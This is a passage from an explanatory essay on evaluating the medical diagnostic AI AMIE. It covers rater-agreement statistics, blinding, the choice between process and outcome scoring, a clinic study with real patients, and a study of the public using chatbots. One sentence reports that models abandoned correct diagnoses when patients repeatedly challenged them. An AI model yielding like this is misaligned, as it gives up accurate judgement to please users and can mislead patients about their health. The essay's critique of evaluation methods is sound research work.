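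Agreement between raters is reassuring only if they could easily have disagreed. The AMIE supplement reports how often specialists agreed on whether AMIE did at least as well as the doctor. It uses Randolph's kappa, which for a yes-or-no question equals twice the proportion of pairs of raters who agree, minus 1. A kappa of 0.75 therefore means that two specialists agreed 87.5% of the time. But the answer was usually yes, so two specialists would often have agreed by chance.

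Suppose each specialist answered yes 95% of the time without reading the case. Two of them would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), which gives a kappa of 0.81. Saab and colleagues class anything above 0.8 as "almost perfect" agreement. They had a reason to use this statistic, because other common ones are unreliable when nearly all the answers are the same. A more informative measure would be how often the specialists agreed that a particular plan was acceptable, with separate figures for the hard scenarios.

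Agreement also doesn't show that a scale measures the right thing. The first referee was concerned that nobody outside the team had validated the management reasoning scale, which includes the item on competing priorities. Palepu and colleagues accepted this and described the scale as a pilot.

Raters who recognise the AI system's style may mark it differently. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with real patients and took more steps than the simulated trial to prevent this. They used a language model to put AMIE's plans and the doctors' plans into the same format, and cut the longer list of diagnoses to match the shorter one. This only partly hid which plans were AMIE's. The raters guessed in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared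 with the 50% expected by chance.

Testers have to decide whether to mark the process or the outcome. If they marked only safety in the scenarios with hidden sildenafil, an AI system that never prescribes nitrates would pass every one without asking about medicines. They therefore also have to take marks off in the base scenario if the system withholds nitrates, the quickest relief for an attack, from a man with ordinary angina.

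Marking the process has the opposite weakness, because it can reward questions that make no difference. Physicians who read AMIE's conversations with real patients judged that it could acceptably leave out the family history in 43 of 98. Under a fixed checklist, it would have lost a mark each time. A sensible compromise is to judge the outcome by whether the plan is safe and useful, and to give process marks only for questions whose answers could change the plan. Asking about the man's medicines would always earn a mark, because a nitrate spray is one of the likely treatments.

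### AMIE with real patients

Brodeur and colleagues ran their study at a primary care clinic in Boston from April to November 2025. Before an urgent appointment, 100 adults described their problem to AMIE by text chat, and 98 then saw a doctor as planned. AMIE gave the patients a list of possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. This version ran on Gemini 2.5, a newer model than the one in the simulated trial.

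Eight weeks later, a panel used each patient's records to establish the final diagnosis. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list for 90% of patients, among the first three for 75% and first for 56%.

These figures probably overstate AMIE's accuracy somewhat. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the panel relied on a clinician's judgement. The researchers had sent AMIE's conversation, with its list of diagnoses, to the doctor before the visit. Doctors who had read it said it definitely or probably changed what they did in 57% of cases. AMIE may therefore have influenced some of the diagnoses that the researchers later used to assess it. Its accuracy was slightly higher when no test had confirmed the diagnosis, as one would expect if it had influenced the doctors, but the difference was not significant.

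The study had no comparison group of patients who saw a doctor without talking to AMIE first, so it can't show whether AMIE made care better or worse. Physicians also rated diagnoses and plans from AMIE and from the doctors without knowing the source. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money.

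In the simulated trial, by contrast, AMIE had been well ahead of the doctors. Unlike them, the doctors in the clinic could examine the patient, read the medical record and see AMIE's conversation with the patient. A lead over doctors who can only type may therefore be weak evidence of how a system compares with doctors working normally.

A physician watched all 100 conversations and never had to stop one for safety reasons, but the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%. The patients knew someone was watching, and the researchers think this made them less likely to challenge AMIE with things they had read online. Repeated challenges of that kind made models abandon correct diagnoses in experiments by Manoranjan and colleagues.

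Few of the study's patients probably resembled those in hard scenarios. The clinic's staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, and the study accepted only people with a single main complaint who could use a computer. It excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits, but only 39% of the participants were known to be 50 or older. The supervising physicians noticed that older patients often needed longer conversations, partly because they had long lists of medicines and complex histories.

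At least two patients had given the clinic an incomplete or misleading reason for their visit. Their chats with AMIE revealed that one wanted to discuss something related to pregnancy and the other a mental health problem. The study's rules then required the researchers to exclude both patients.

The physicians who read the conversations judged the medication history inadequate in only one case. But a transcript doesn't show medicines that the patient never mentioned. Comparing the transcripts with pharmacy records would give a better idea of how often AMIE missed a medicine.

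The patients gave AMIE lower ratings than actors had in earlier studies, and fewer than half thought it seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. Brodeur and colleagues suggest the lower ratings may reflect a basic limitation of tests with actors. Actors aren't disclosing their own secrets, so a simulated consultation may be a poor guide to whether people will trust a system with private information.

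The researchers also tracked AMIE's list of diagnoses through each conversation. In conversations that ended with the right diagnosis, the list was already much more accurate after the first exchange than in the others, and further questions improved it. Further questions didn't help in the other conversations. AMIE's confidence rose in both groups, so a clinic could not use that rise to identify patients whose diagnosis needed checking. Studies that the researchers cite suggest that doctors' confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy.

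### Members of the public with chatbots

A second study of real people is a stronger reason for caution about simulation. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led randomised study of members of the public who used chatbots for medical help. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read a sample of 30 conversations and found that people often gave the chatbots incomplete or incorrect information, and that the chatbots sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information.

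The team concluded that existing benchmarks and simulated interactions fail to predict the problems that arise when people use these models. A sample of 30 can't establish how common each problem is, but it does support the main reason for writing hard scenarios, which is that people leave things out and get things wrong without a script. Replacing people with simulated users can therefore hide the problem a test is meant to find.

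The finding doesn't show that every simulator would fail in the same way. One that reveals facts at the pace of recorded patients, like the simulator by Schlager and colleagues, might come closer to real users. Its designers would still have to compare its mistakes with those of real users, because a simulated patient can disclose the wrong facts at a realistic pace.

Neither study can show whether a good score on hard scenarios predicts good care. To find out, researchers would need to test several systems on matched base and hard scenarios, and then with real patients who have several diseases and long lists of medicines. If the systems whose scores drop least on the hard scenarios also miss the fewest medicines in the patients' pharmacy records, the scenarios measure something that matters in a clinic.
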